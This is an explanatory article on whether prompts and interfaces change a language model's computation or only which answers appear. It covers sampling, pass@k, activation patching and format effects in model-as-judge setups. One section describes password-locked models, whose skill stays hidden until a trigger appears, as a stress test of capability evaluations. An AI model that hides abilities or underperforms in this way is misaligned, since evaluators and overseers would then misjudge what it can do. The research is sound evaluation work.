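# Do interfaces and prompts change what a language model can reason about, or only which answers appear?

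## The question, and how a model turns a prompt into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. People apply the network to a task through an interface, which consists of the wording of the prompt, the required form of the answer, the operator's standing instructions, the amount the model can write, any tools or memory, and the software that connects these parts. Changing the interface without changing the network often produces different answers, and sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers disagree about why. The new interface may only affect which of the answers the model could already produce appears. It may instead change the computation that leads to the answer, or move part of the work outside the model.

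An invented example shows the difficulty. A warehouse holds 17 crates, eight lorries arrive with 26 crates each, and then 59 crates leave. Suppose a model is asked how many crates remain and told to reply with only a number. It replies 225, the total before the 59 crates leave. The correct answer is 17 + 8 × 26 − 59 = 166. Someone then asks the same model the same question through an app, which adds some wording to the prompt, runs for a few seconds and displays 166. Over a hundred such problems, the model gets 30 right with the bare prompt and 80 through the app. Nobody has retrained the model, and the user sees only the final numbers.

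### From prompt to answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are common chunks such as a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark, or a few digits. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector starts the token's residual stream. Each position in the text has its own stream, which runs through the network's layers (dozens in a large model). Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

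A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the stream at the end of the warehouse question can receive information from the streams at "17" and "59". A feed-forward part then computes on the information at each position separately. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work, describes a formal account in which the prompt acts as a program and the network as the fixed machine that runs it. In this account, attention routes information, the feed-forward parts do local arithmetic, and the stack of layers composes the steps.

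One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one next token. At the top of the network the last position's stream becomes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The temperature, T, controls how often it picks less likely tokens. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Suppose that after the bare prompt the model gives "225" a probability of 0.45 and "166" a probability of 0.25, and that each number is a single token. Greedy decoding returns 225 every time, while sampling at T = 1 returns 166 in about a quarter of the attempts.

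The chosen token is added to the text and the network runs again. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, and a calculation uses them up when each step needs the result of the step before. Only a token that the model writes can carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. If the model writes "208" for the crates on the lorries, for example, every layer of the next pass can use that result. Extra text also adds positions where computation can happen, whatever the text says. But a layer can take in from earlier positions only what the layers below it have produced there, so extra positions allow more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

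### What an interface can alter

Training sets the network's weights, and they stay the same under every interface. Four things can differ: the input text, the number of forward passes before the answer, the information available, and the work done outside the model.

| Part of the interface | In the warehouse example | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "How many remain?" or "Count carefully" | The input; the number of passes only if the wording draws out a longer reply |
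| Answer format | A bare number, a sentence, a choice from A to E | The input; the number of passes before the verdict; the tokens open to sampling, where software enforces the format |
| System prompt (the operator's instructions, placed ahead of the user's message) | "You are a stock clerk" | The input, including any facts the operator adds |
| Room to write | Space for 208 and 225 before the answer | The number of passes, and the input to the later ones |
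| Tools | A calculator | The information available and the work done outside |
| Memory | Yesterday's stock count, kept by software | The information available; also the work done outside, if software searches or condenses what it kept |

What people call "a prompt" is often a combination of text, model calls and software. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Their method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model writes out its reasoning. Software then joins the question, the reasoning and an answer trigger, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and calls the model again. A parser takes the first part of the second reply that fits the expected answer format, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

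Changing only the answer trigger can change a score substantially. In one task, a coin starts heads up, people take turns flipping it or leaving it, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Without written reasoning, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 12.8% with a trigger fitted to the answer format and 53.8% with the plain trigger "The answer is". With written reasoning and the plain trigger, it scored 87.8%. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the rise from 12.8% to 53.8% is poor evidence that the model tracked the coin any better. More likely, it produced a yes or no that the parser could read. Guessing cannot explain the further rise to 87.8% with written reasoning.

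### Three explanations for one gain

*Selection* means that the interface changes which of the answers within the model's reach comes out. On this explanation, the app in the warehouse example only words the question better. The network computes both 225 and 166 in a single pass under either interface, and the app's wording makes 166 the more likely answer. Researchers can test whether an answer is within reach by sampling repeatedly and reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

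*Process change* means that the interface changes which computations the model carries out between question and answer. Here the app lets the model write 8 × 26 = 208, then 17 + 208 = 225, then 225 − 59 = 166, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. The app hides everything except the last number.

With *system extension*, something outside the model does part of the work. The app might ask the model to turn the story into the expression 17 + 8 × 26 − 59 and send that to a calculator. The model then only translates the words into arithmetic, and it may be no better at subtraction than it was under the bare prompt.

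All three accounts predict the same 80 out of 100. Testing another thousand problems of the same kind would make the figure more precise but would not help decide between the accounts. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues more generally that a model's sensitivity to its prompt does not show what kind of change has taken place.

Any change to the prompt changes the numbers in the residual stream, so in a trivial sense every new prompt is a process change. The term is useful only if it means that under one interface the model computes an intermediate result, or takes a route to the answer, that is absent under the other. Showing this usually requires examining the model's internal states, for instance with activation patching, which copies states from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match.

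The explanations can also combine. "Count carefully" may make a worked solution the most likely kind of text to follow, which is selection, and the worked solution may then make a new computation possible. If the model could not have reached 166 without the written steps, the gain is a process change, regardless of what led the model to write them.

### Where the dispute began

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 in a paper that called language models "few-shot learners". The model did better when the prompt contained a few solved examples, and many readers took this to mean that it learned the task from those examples. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued instead that the examples mostly *locate* a task the model learned in training. Its main case was translation from French to English. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach the vocabulary or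 grammar of French, so the model must have learned them in training.

They tested this by rewriting the prompt for a model they believed had 13 billion parameters. Their reproduction of OpenAI's prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. A plainer prompt, with just the names of the two languages and colons, scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. Task location predicts this result, because examples should add nothing once the prompt makes the task obvious. With a single example, the plainer prompt's score fell to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

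The evidence is thin, though. Reynolds and McDonell had the budget to test only one task. On a smaller model, the plain prompt without examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of the ten-example prompt it was supposed to beat. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples on the larger model. This was higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained, and they could not rerun the test. Translation also favors the theory because it relies heavily on stored knowledge, while the warehouse problem requires little knowledge and several dependent steps.

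For problems of that sort, Reynolds and McDonell argued instead that a question forcing a verdict on the first token limits the computation to one pass and deprives the model of "scratch space". Their paper therefore contains a process view as well as the selection view. They combined the two when they remarked that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems, so a short phrase need only signal when to use one.

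A related idea that became popular on AI alignment forums is that a language model simulates whatever process might have produced the text so far, and the prompt determines which part of the simulation we see. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog post about the idea, dates the essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. If this idea is right, a wrong answer can be a faithful continuation of the prompt. For example, a prompt that looks like a careless exchange on a message board makes a careless reply more likely. This is also a selection view, but the prompt selects characters and situations as well as tasks.

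The early papers on chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, also mostly used wording that suggests prompting selects an ability the model already has. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote of reasoning ability that a simple method "unlocked", and Kojima and colleagues wrote of knowledge "hidden inside" models. But Wei and colleagues also listed as an advantage that a model can spend additional computation on problems with more steps, which is a claim about process. An earlier line of work had used the language of process from the start. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as intermediate computations.

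It is still an open theoretical question whether a prompt locates a task within what the model learned in training, or whether the network runs something like a learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. Gan and colleagues list this among the field's fundamental problems. In support of the first view, experiments have found that giving the examples random labels reduces models' accuracy only slightly. In support of the second, proofs show that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out steps of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) within a forward pass. Many of these proofs use hand-chosen weights or a simplified attention mechanism, so they show that such a network could work this way, not that a commercial model does.

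### What a failed test shows

The question matters in practice because it affects how we interpret a model's failures. In July 2020 Gwern (2020), a writer who had experimented with GPT-3 at length, reminded its users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti drew the same lesson in the post *GPT-3* (2020), that a failure proves the prompt did not work but not that the model can't do the task.

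What a low score implies for safety depends on why the app scores higher. Suppose a safety evaluator sees only the bare prompt's score of 30 out of 100. If the app's prompt only selects better answers that the model could already give, 30 badly understates the model's ability, and a user could get those answers with better wording. If the gain comes from writing out steps, 30 may be a fair measure of what the model can do in one pass, but the evaluator would be wrong to assume that users will limit it to one pass. If the gain comes from a calculator, 30 may be about right for the model alone but quite wrong for the product people use.

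Reynolds and McDonell proposed a partial remedy: report scores with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, GPT-3 had often continued with another French sentence or a row of underscores instead of a translation. If 40 of the 70 failures in the warehouse test were of this kind, the model got 30 of its 60 real attempts right, which is 50% rather than 30%.

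Gwern's rule also has a limit. Applied without restriction, it would make every failure uninformative, since there is always another prompt to try. A failure is more informative when there is reason to think that no rewording could have helped. The network's fixed depth can provide such a reason. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, better wording will not reliably produce the right answer while the model has to give it in a single pass.

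## How an experiment could tell the explanations apart

To distinguish between selection, process change and system extension, an experiment must measure something for which they predict different results. System extension is the easiest to check, by switching off the calculator and seeing whether the gain disappears. Selection and process change are harder to separate because both happen inside the network and produce the same printed number. Five kinds of test can provide evidence, but each can mislead.

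### Repeated sampling

An experimenter can ask each question many times, both through the app and with the bare prompt, and compare pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the app only selects a better answer, the bare prompt should also produce that answer given enough tries. If the app makes a new computation possible, extra tries with the bare prompt should produce little beyond lucky guesses.

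The usual estimator comes from the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gives 200 answers to a problem and two are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 198/200, or 1%. For k = 100 the fraction reduces to (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), about 0.25, which is the chance that both correct answers sit in the half that nobody drew. So pass@100 is about 75%.

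Chen and colleagues show that putting the 1% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 63%, produces a biased estimate. It is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises. Their own formula is right on average but varies widely for a single problem. One correct answer in 200 gives 50% and three give 88%, so the estimates are useful mainly when averaged over many problems.

On 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one try and 70.2% with 100. Programs suit this test because a model is unlikely to write a working function by luck. Problems with short answers don't suit it, because random guessing among 30 possible answers finds the right one within 100 tries 97% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter model solved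 every problem within 8,192 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 tries because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right number by luck when there are more tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead reports the whole curve from 1 to 256 tries, because a change to a model can raise the share of problems solved in one try and lower the share solved within 256.

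Sampling can also overstate what the model can do. If the two correct replies out of 200 are the only two in which the model wrote out its working despite the instruction, they do not show that it can reach 166 in one pass. To rule this out, the experimenter has to read the replies or enforce the format.

In the stronger claim that a model could *never* give some answer under the bare prompt, "never" has to mean "less often than some stated rate". Taken literally, the claim is false for any answer, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. Every text therefore has some chance of appearing, and with unlimited tries pass@k goes to 1 on every problem. Software can discard unlikely tokens before sampling (Chen and colleagues kept only the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability), but an answer that never appears under such a limit may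 be missing because of the cutoff rather than the network.

Dragoi and colleagues build that rate into their measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its tries. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But the first covers every problem at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while the second covers half at both thresholds. On five sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model covered 14.9% of the problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights that concentrate on thresholds near zero as k grows. For k = 100 the average threshold is about 0.01, so pass@100 depends heavily on rare successes.

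The threshold also determines how many samples an experimenter needs to support a negative claim. If none of 200 answers is right, the experimenter can rule out a success rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of one in a thousand. That may be enough for a user who asks once, but not for an evaluator worried about someone who can generate a million answers and check them automatically.

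### Input that carries no information

Another approach is to add uninformative text, such as a row of dots, between the warehouse question and the answer. This gives the model more positions for computation but no facts about the crates.

If the dots raise the score by giving the network room for useful computation, which would be a process change, the gain should grow with the number of dots before it levels off. It should also be concentrated in problems with parts that the network can work on in parallel, and replacing the dots with another neutral symbol should make little difference. The dots might instead raise the score by selection, making the text look like a passage in which a considered answer follows. In that case, a few dots should work about as well as a hundred, the choice of symbol should matter, and scores on easy recall questions might also rise.

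The same method can test written reasoning. If a model does better after writing 208 and 225, the experimenter can replace those numbers with the same number of meaningless tokens. If the gain remains, it came from the extra positions or simply from the reply looking longer. If the gain disappears, it depended on the tokens' content, but the test still doesn't show whether that content passed on a result or only influenced the style of the reply.

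A null result is weak evidence here. A network may not use dots because its training never rewarded using them, and Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, mention later studies in which models did use extra computation without reasoning in words. Input that carries no information is also hard to find. Counting from 1 to 50 adds numbers to an arithmetic problem, and dots can suggest hesitation or an unfinished form.

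### Activation patching

Behavior alone may not show whether the network computed 166 under the bare prompt but still output 225, or never computed 166. An experimenter can look inside the network with activation patching. This uses the bare prompt and a second prompt that adds "Count carefully", with both replies restricted to a single number. The experimenter runs the model on each prompt and stores the vectors in the residual stream. In a third run, on the bare prompt again, software overwrites the vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the "Count carefully" run, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the output shifts from 225 toward 166, the copied vector carried something that affects the answer. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where differences between the two runs affect the answer.

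Researchers commonly measure the shift using the difference between two token scores, here z(166) − z(225). If this difference is −0.6 under the bare prompt, +2.4 under "Count carefully" and +1.8 after the patch, the patch has recovered (1.8 + 0.6)/(2.4 + 0.6), or 80%, of the wording's effect.

So far, this shows only where the effect occurs. To learn what the vector carries, the experimenter can take it from a *different* problem, also asked with "Count carefully", whose answer is 90. If the patched run returns 90, the vector contained the finished answer. If it returns 166, the vector contained nothing about the other problem's numbers and acted as a kind of switch.

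A switch might release an answer that the network had already computed, or it might start a new computation. An experimenter could distinguish these by looking for an intermediate result in the bare run. They could change the question so that the lorries bring 27 crates each, which makes their total 216 instead of 208. They could then copy vectors from that run into the original one, both under the bare prompt, at places where the product might be represented. If some patch moves the wrong answer from 225 to 233, the network was computing the product and using it even though its answer was wrong. Selection predicts that the intermediate results needed for 166 exist under both prompts, and that the runs differ only where the network chooses an output. Process change predicts that at least one of those results exists under only one prompt.

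Patching can mislead in several ways. Copying the last position's vector at the top layer always transfers the answer, so it doesn't show how the network got it. A patch may have no effect because another part of the network carries the same information. It may also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, so that the output is an artifact. When one interface includes two hundred tokens of written reasoning, most of those positions have no counterpart under the other. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

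Holtzman and Tan object to treating the study of a model's internals as more scientific than prompting. They argue that prompting is behavioral science, that it has uncovered most of what we know language models can do, and that some popular tools for reading internal states are unreliable. One of their examples is a study that found, by carefully varying prompts and without examining the network's internals, that a model could decode a simple letter-shifting cipher but had trouble encoding the same cipher. But they too regard the two methods as complementary. For the narrower question of whether 208 was present in a run that printed 225, examining the internals is a much more direct test.

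### Proofs about a single pass

For some problems, a mathematical proof can rule out selection before anyone runs an experiment. The proof shows that no network of a given design and depth, whatever its weights, can solve every instance of the problem in one forward pass, however the prompt is worded. So if a model reliably solves such problems when it can write text before answering, with no tool and no hints in the prompt, some of the necessary computation must have happened in the additional passes.

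The proof is hard to apply to a particular model. Most results of this kind describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and do not give the problem size at which a network with 60 layers fails. They concern whether a network can solve every instance, but a model can get most instances right through a shortcut or from memory. Many also rely on unproven conjectures about computational complexity, or on a simplified network. The warehouse problem, with its three operations, is far too small for any of these results to settle.

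A proof is therefore most useful together with an experiment that makes the problem longer. Process change predicts that single-pass accuracy falls toward guessing as the chain of steps grows, while accuracy with written steps holds up for longer. If selection fully explains the effect, some better wording should restore single-pass accuracy at any length. Making the list of deliveries longer isn't a good enough test, because a network can add the numbers in groups, in parallel. The work is harder to split up this way if each day's delivery depends on whether the previous day's total was odd or even.

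### Models with a planted skill

In all of these tests, when a model fails, nobody knows for certain whether it has the skill, so nobody can check whether the test result is correct. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a skill on purpose.

Greenblatt and colleagues started from a capable model, for instance a programming model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). The examples showed good answers when the prompt contained a password, and the answers of a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters when it did not. The fine-tuned model performed well with the password and poorly without it. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password on programming problems, school competition mathematics, explanations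 of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On the three tasks with long answers, further fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a whole solution. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. Demonstrations from a mediocre model worked less well. They raised the locked model's performance above the mediocre model's, but often left it far below what the locked model achieved with the password.

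They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers and needs no demonstrations. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explanations of faulty code, but only when the locked model had learned to imitate good enough answers. In mathematics, where the weak model was very bad, the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. Repeated sampling would have the same problem. A model can therefore have a low pass@k under one prompt even if a different prompt would bring out the skill at once, so a low pass@k alone cannot refute the selection explanation.

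Greenblatt and colleagues doubt, on several points, that planted skills resemble natural ones. They had trained the good behavior into the model just before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. When they instead locked small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Fine-tuning on the *weak* model's answers also slightly raised correctness on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any further training weakens such a lock. The design shows that the skill is in the weights, but that isn't enough to establish the selection explanation. The locked network might work out the good answer and suppress it, or it might not work it out at all.

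*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests how much training it takes to bring out skills that nobody planted. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A new subject seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so the model probably already had most of what it needed. This is an inference because, unlike with a password, no one knows independently what the model could already do.

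Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to count the bits directly. They record how badly the model predicts each training answer just before it learns from it, subtract the final model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ [ loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples ]

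The loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a model guesses among four options, so its loss is 2 bits per question, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples lowers the loss to 0.2. If the whole drop happens after one example, the sum is 1.8 bits. If the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000, the sum is about 900 bits. The first pattern looks like bringing out a skill and the second like teaching one. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that a few bits in one example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the skill was already present. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer *format* also causes an early drop in loss, which an experimenter could mistake for bringing out a skill.

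These measurements separate latent skills from taught ones, which is different from separating interventions that select an answer from those that change the process producing it. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from a reasoning model recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters, but brought only small gains or losses in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Twenty-nine examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the larger model presumably already had the ability. But it learned to imitate long written solutions, and writing one changes the computation that comes before the answer.

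### Equal tokens, equal attempts, equal information

Any comparison between two interfaces needs to hold three quantities equal, or at least report them.

The number of tokens generated before the answer limits how much the network can compute before answering, and the comparison with dots holds this number fixed. The user, however, pays for the total number of tokens generated. If the model generates 300 tokens per question in the app and three with the bare prompt, a fair test of efficiency allows 100 bare-prompt answers for each answer from the app.

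A difference in the number of attempts can produce the whole warehouse result. If the model solves every problem 30% of the time with the bare prompt, an app that makes five hidden attempts and keeps any correct answer will score 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if the model always solves 30 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 70, five attempts won't raise the score. This is another reason to look at the success rate on each problem.

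Someone also has to recognize the correct answer among the five. A version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of the Python problems with one try, and 77.5% with 100 tries and unit tests to pick out a program that worked. When Chen and colleagues took away the tests and chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from sampling thus depended on a checker outside the model, without which a correct answer among the samples may be of little use.

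Equal information is the hardest to arrange, because information can enter through solved examples, hints, documentation for a tool, or the experimenter's choice of the best of fifty prompts. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave a model's weights unchanged and use a small added network to amplify some of its internal activations. This raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.4% to 38.4% on a harder version of MMLU, but they had trained the added network on 70% of that benchmark, with the correct answers as a reward, and the plain model was not given the same examples. On benchmarks not used for training, the same network raised scores by 3 to 5 points on two sets of graduate-level science questions and by 0.1 on another broad academic test, but lowered them by 2.3 on grade-school arithmetic. Some of the gain therefore carries over,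 but a good part of it seems specific to the benchmark that supplied the training data. A fairer baseline would give the plain model the same examples in some other way, such as ordinary fine-tuning, which Pan and colleagues include among their comparisons.

### What "can" means

Even if all the tests succeed and everyone agrees that the model reaches 166 when allowed to write and almost never otherwise, people may still disagree over whether it *can* solve the problem.

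Linguists and developmental psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies the distinction to machine learning, to examine when a machine's strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. Selection fits this distinction well, because it means the model had the competence and the bare prompt spoiled the performance. Process change fits it badly, because a model that has to write down 208 is like a person who needs pencil and paper for long multiplication, and we say both that she can multiply and that she can't do it in her head.

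If every failure can be attributed to performance rather than competence, no result counts against the claim that a model has the skill. The experimenter therefore has to state in advance which conditions count as interference. The opposite error is to underrate the model by holding it to an unfair standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", in which people score nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. An example would be comparing a model's one-pass answers with those of people who had scrap paper.

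Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. They call this definition informal and concede that it makes it very hard to show that a model lacks a capability. It is also unclear whether a prompt counts as reasonable if it supplies the method but not the answers, such as one that lists the steps for a warehouse problem.

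In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a philosophical account on which a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a language model is an agent. On this account, a model that continues a French sentence in French has not shown that it cannot translate, because it wasn't attempting a translation. An evaluator who adopts the account must also specify what counts as a query and what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin allow the success condition to refer to the model's internal states as well as its output, so activation patching could be direct evidence about a capability.

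They also define "the model" as the function that turns tokens into scores, and treat everything else, including the software that picks the next token, as background conditions. They regard this definition as largely a matter of convention. Their rule is that a feature that stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, they would speak of a new model.

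Both halves of the proposal are open to objections. "Reliably" requires a threshold, the same τ that repeated sampling needs, and a model may have the capability at a threshold of 20% and lack it at 80%. "Tried" needs a test that does not depend on success, because the definition is circular if the only sign that the model tried is a correct answer. Under the rule about fixed features, what a model can do may change when evaluators change their habits, even if no network changes. If every evaluation included a calculator, the calculator would count as part of the model, so using it would not count as system extension.

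One could avoid all this by defining capability only by observed performance, without trying to infer hidden capacities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. It does not count a single failed item as a capability failure, since ambiguous wording or a parser error may be the cause. This definition works for deciding what to train next but works poorly for safety. A password-locked model performs consistently badly until someone types the password, so tests run without the password would miss what it can do.

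The safest way to report a comparison of interfaces is to state only the network, the interface, the problems, the solve rate, and the number of tokens and attempts allowed. Researchers can decide whether to call the result a capability after the tests have shown where the gain came from.

| Test | Selection predicts | Process change predicts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Right answers turn up under the old interface too | Few right answers there beyond guessing | Guessable answers inflate pass@k; a locked skill may never appear |
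| Input without information | Any gain depends on the symbol and hardly on the amount | Gain grows with the amount, then levels off | The model may not have learned to use the extra room |
| Activation patching | The needed intermediate results exist under both interfaces | At least one exists under only one of them | Duplicate routes hide effects; patches can create unnatural states |
| One-pass proofs, with longer problems | Better wording restores single-pass accuracy | Single-pass accuracy collapses, written steps hold up | Proofs rarely cover the sizes that people test |
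| Planted or latent skills | A few bits of training bring the skill out | The same, if those bits start a new way of working | Planted skills may be easier to find than natural ones |

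## Answer formats: the same judgment asked for as a score, a label or JSON

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, for instance to score a benchmark or moderate content. The grade can depend on the answer format they request. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Gemma-3-12B two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

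Human raters had scored the pair at 4 or more, so the rating of 3 is a little low and the label is plainly wrong. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, though, since 3 is the middle of the scale. If selection explains the difference, the network assesses the two sentences the same way under both prompts, and the format only affects how that assessment becomes a token. If the process changes, the network assesses the sentences differently when prompted for a label. Room to write doesn't explain the difference, because both prompts require the answer in the next token.

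### Looking for the judgment inside the network

Feldhus and colleagues studied five open models: Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a reply was, and how positive a Yelp review was. Each task had a rating prompt and a label prompt for the same items.

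To find the parts of the network that produce a rating, one study paired prompts of equal length that had opposite correct answers, such as one with two similar sentences and one with two unrelated sentences. It measured the output as an expected rating, Σ r × P(r), where P(r) is the probability of the digit r. A model that gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 3.4, although it prints 3.

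Activation patching would be too slow for every connection between components. In Gemma-3-12B the grammar task alone has about 1.46 million candidates. They therefore estimated the effect of each patch from a sender S to a receiver R as

score = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

The first factor is the difference in the sender's output between the two items. The second, the gradient, measures how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change at the receiver. When the estimates were tested with real patches, in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

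They traced a second circuit for the label prompt. They use *latent evaluator* for the connections in both circuits and *task formatters* for those in only one. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits together contained 17 attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Three heads were in both circuits, nine were only in the rating circuit, and five were only in the label circuit.

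The shared components, or evaluator, might do something more general than judging, such as reading the sentence. To check, Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's outputs to zero and asked the model factual questions, then repeated the test with the same number of random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to 20% without the random components. Disrupting the evaluator's connections made judgment collapse on every rating task they tested.

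This control is weaker than it sounds. A 30-point loss is not negligible, even if random damage causes a larger one. In Gemma-3-27B, removing either the evaluator or a random set left clinical knowledge almost unchanged, so the comparison shows little for that model. According to the paper's appendix, the judgment test replaced signals with those from the opposite item instead of zeroing them, which by design pushes the output toward the opposite answer.

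### Moving a judgment from one format to the other

A more direct test transfers activations between formats. Feldhus and colleagues ran the rating prompt on an item that received a high score and saved the evaluator's activations. They then ran the label prompt on an item that would normally get a negative answer, and replaced the evaluator's activations with the saved ones. If those activations carry the judgment, the label should flip to "Yes". The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

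| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Helpfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7* | 4.0 | 5.1 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0* | 4.2 | – | 22.2* | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 7.7* | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 5.3* | 1.1 |

This is good evidence for selection in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations transferred from a run that was about to print a digit made another run print "Yes", and never "5", so the later layers converted them into the new format's vocabulary. But the transfer flipped more than half of the labels in only 7 of the 24 combinations.

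Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches. The entailment prompt, for example, has three competing labels, which may split the transferred signal. Competition among three labels can't explain the 5.1% for similarity in Qwen2.5-14B, because that task has only two. They concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activity is specific to the format, which would count against selection.

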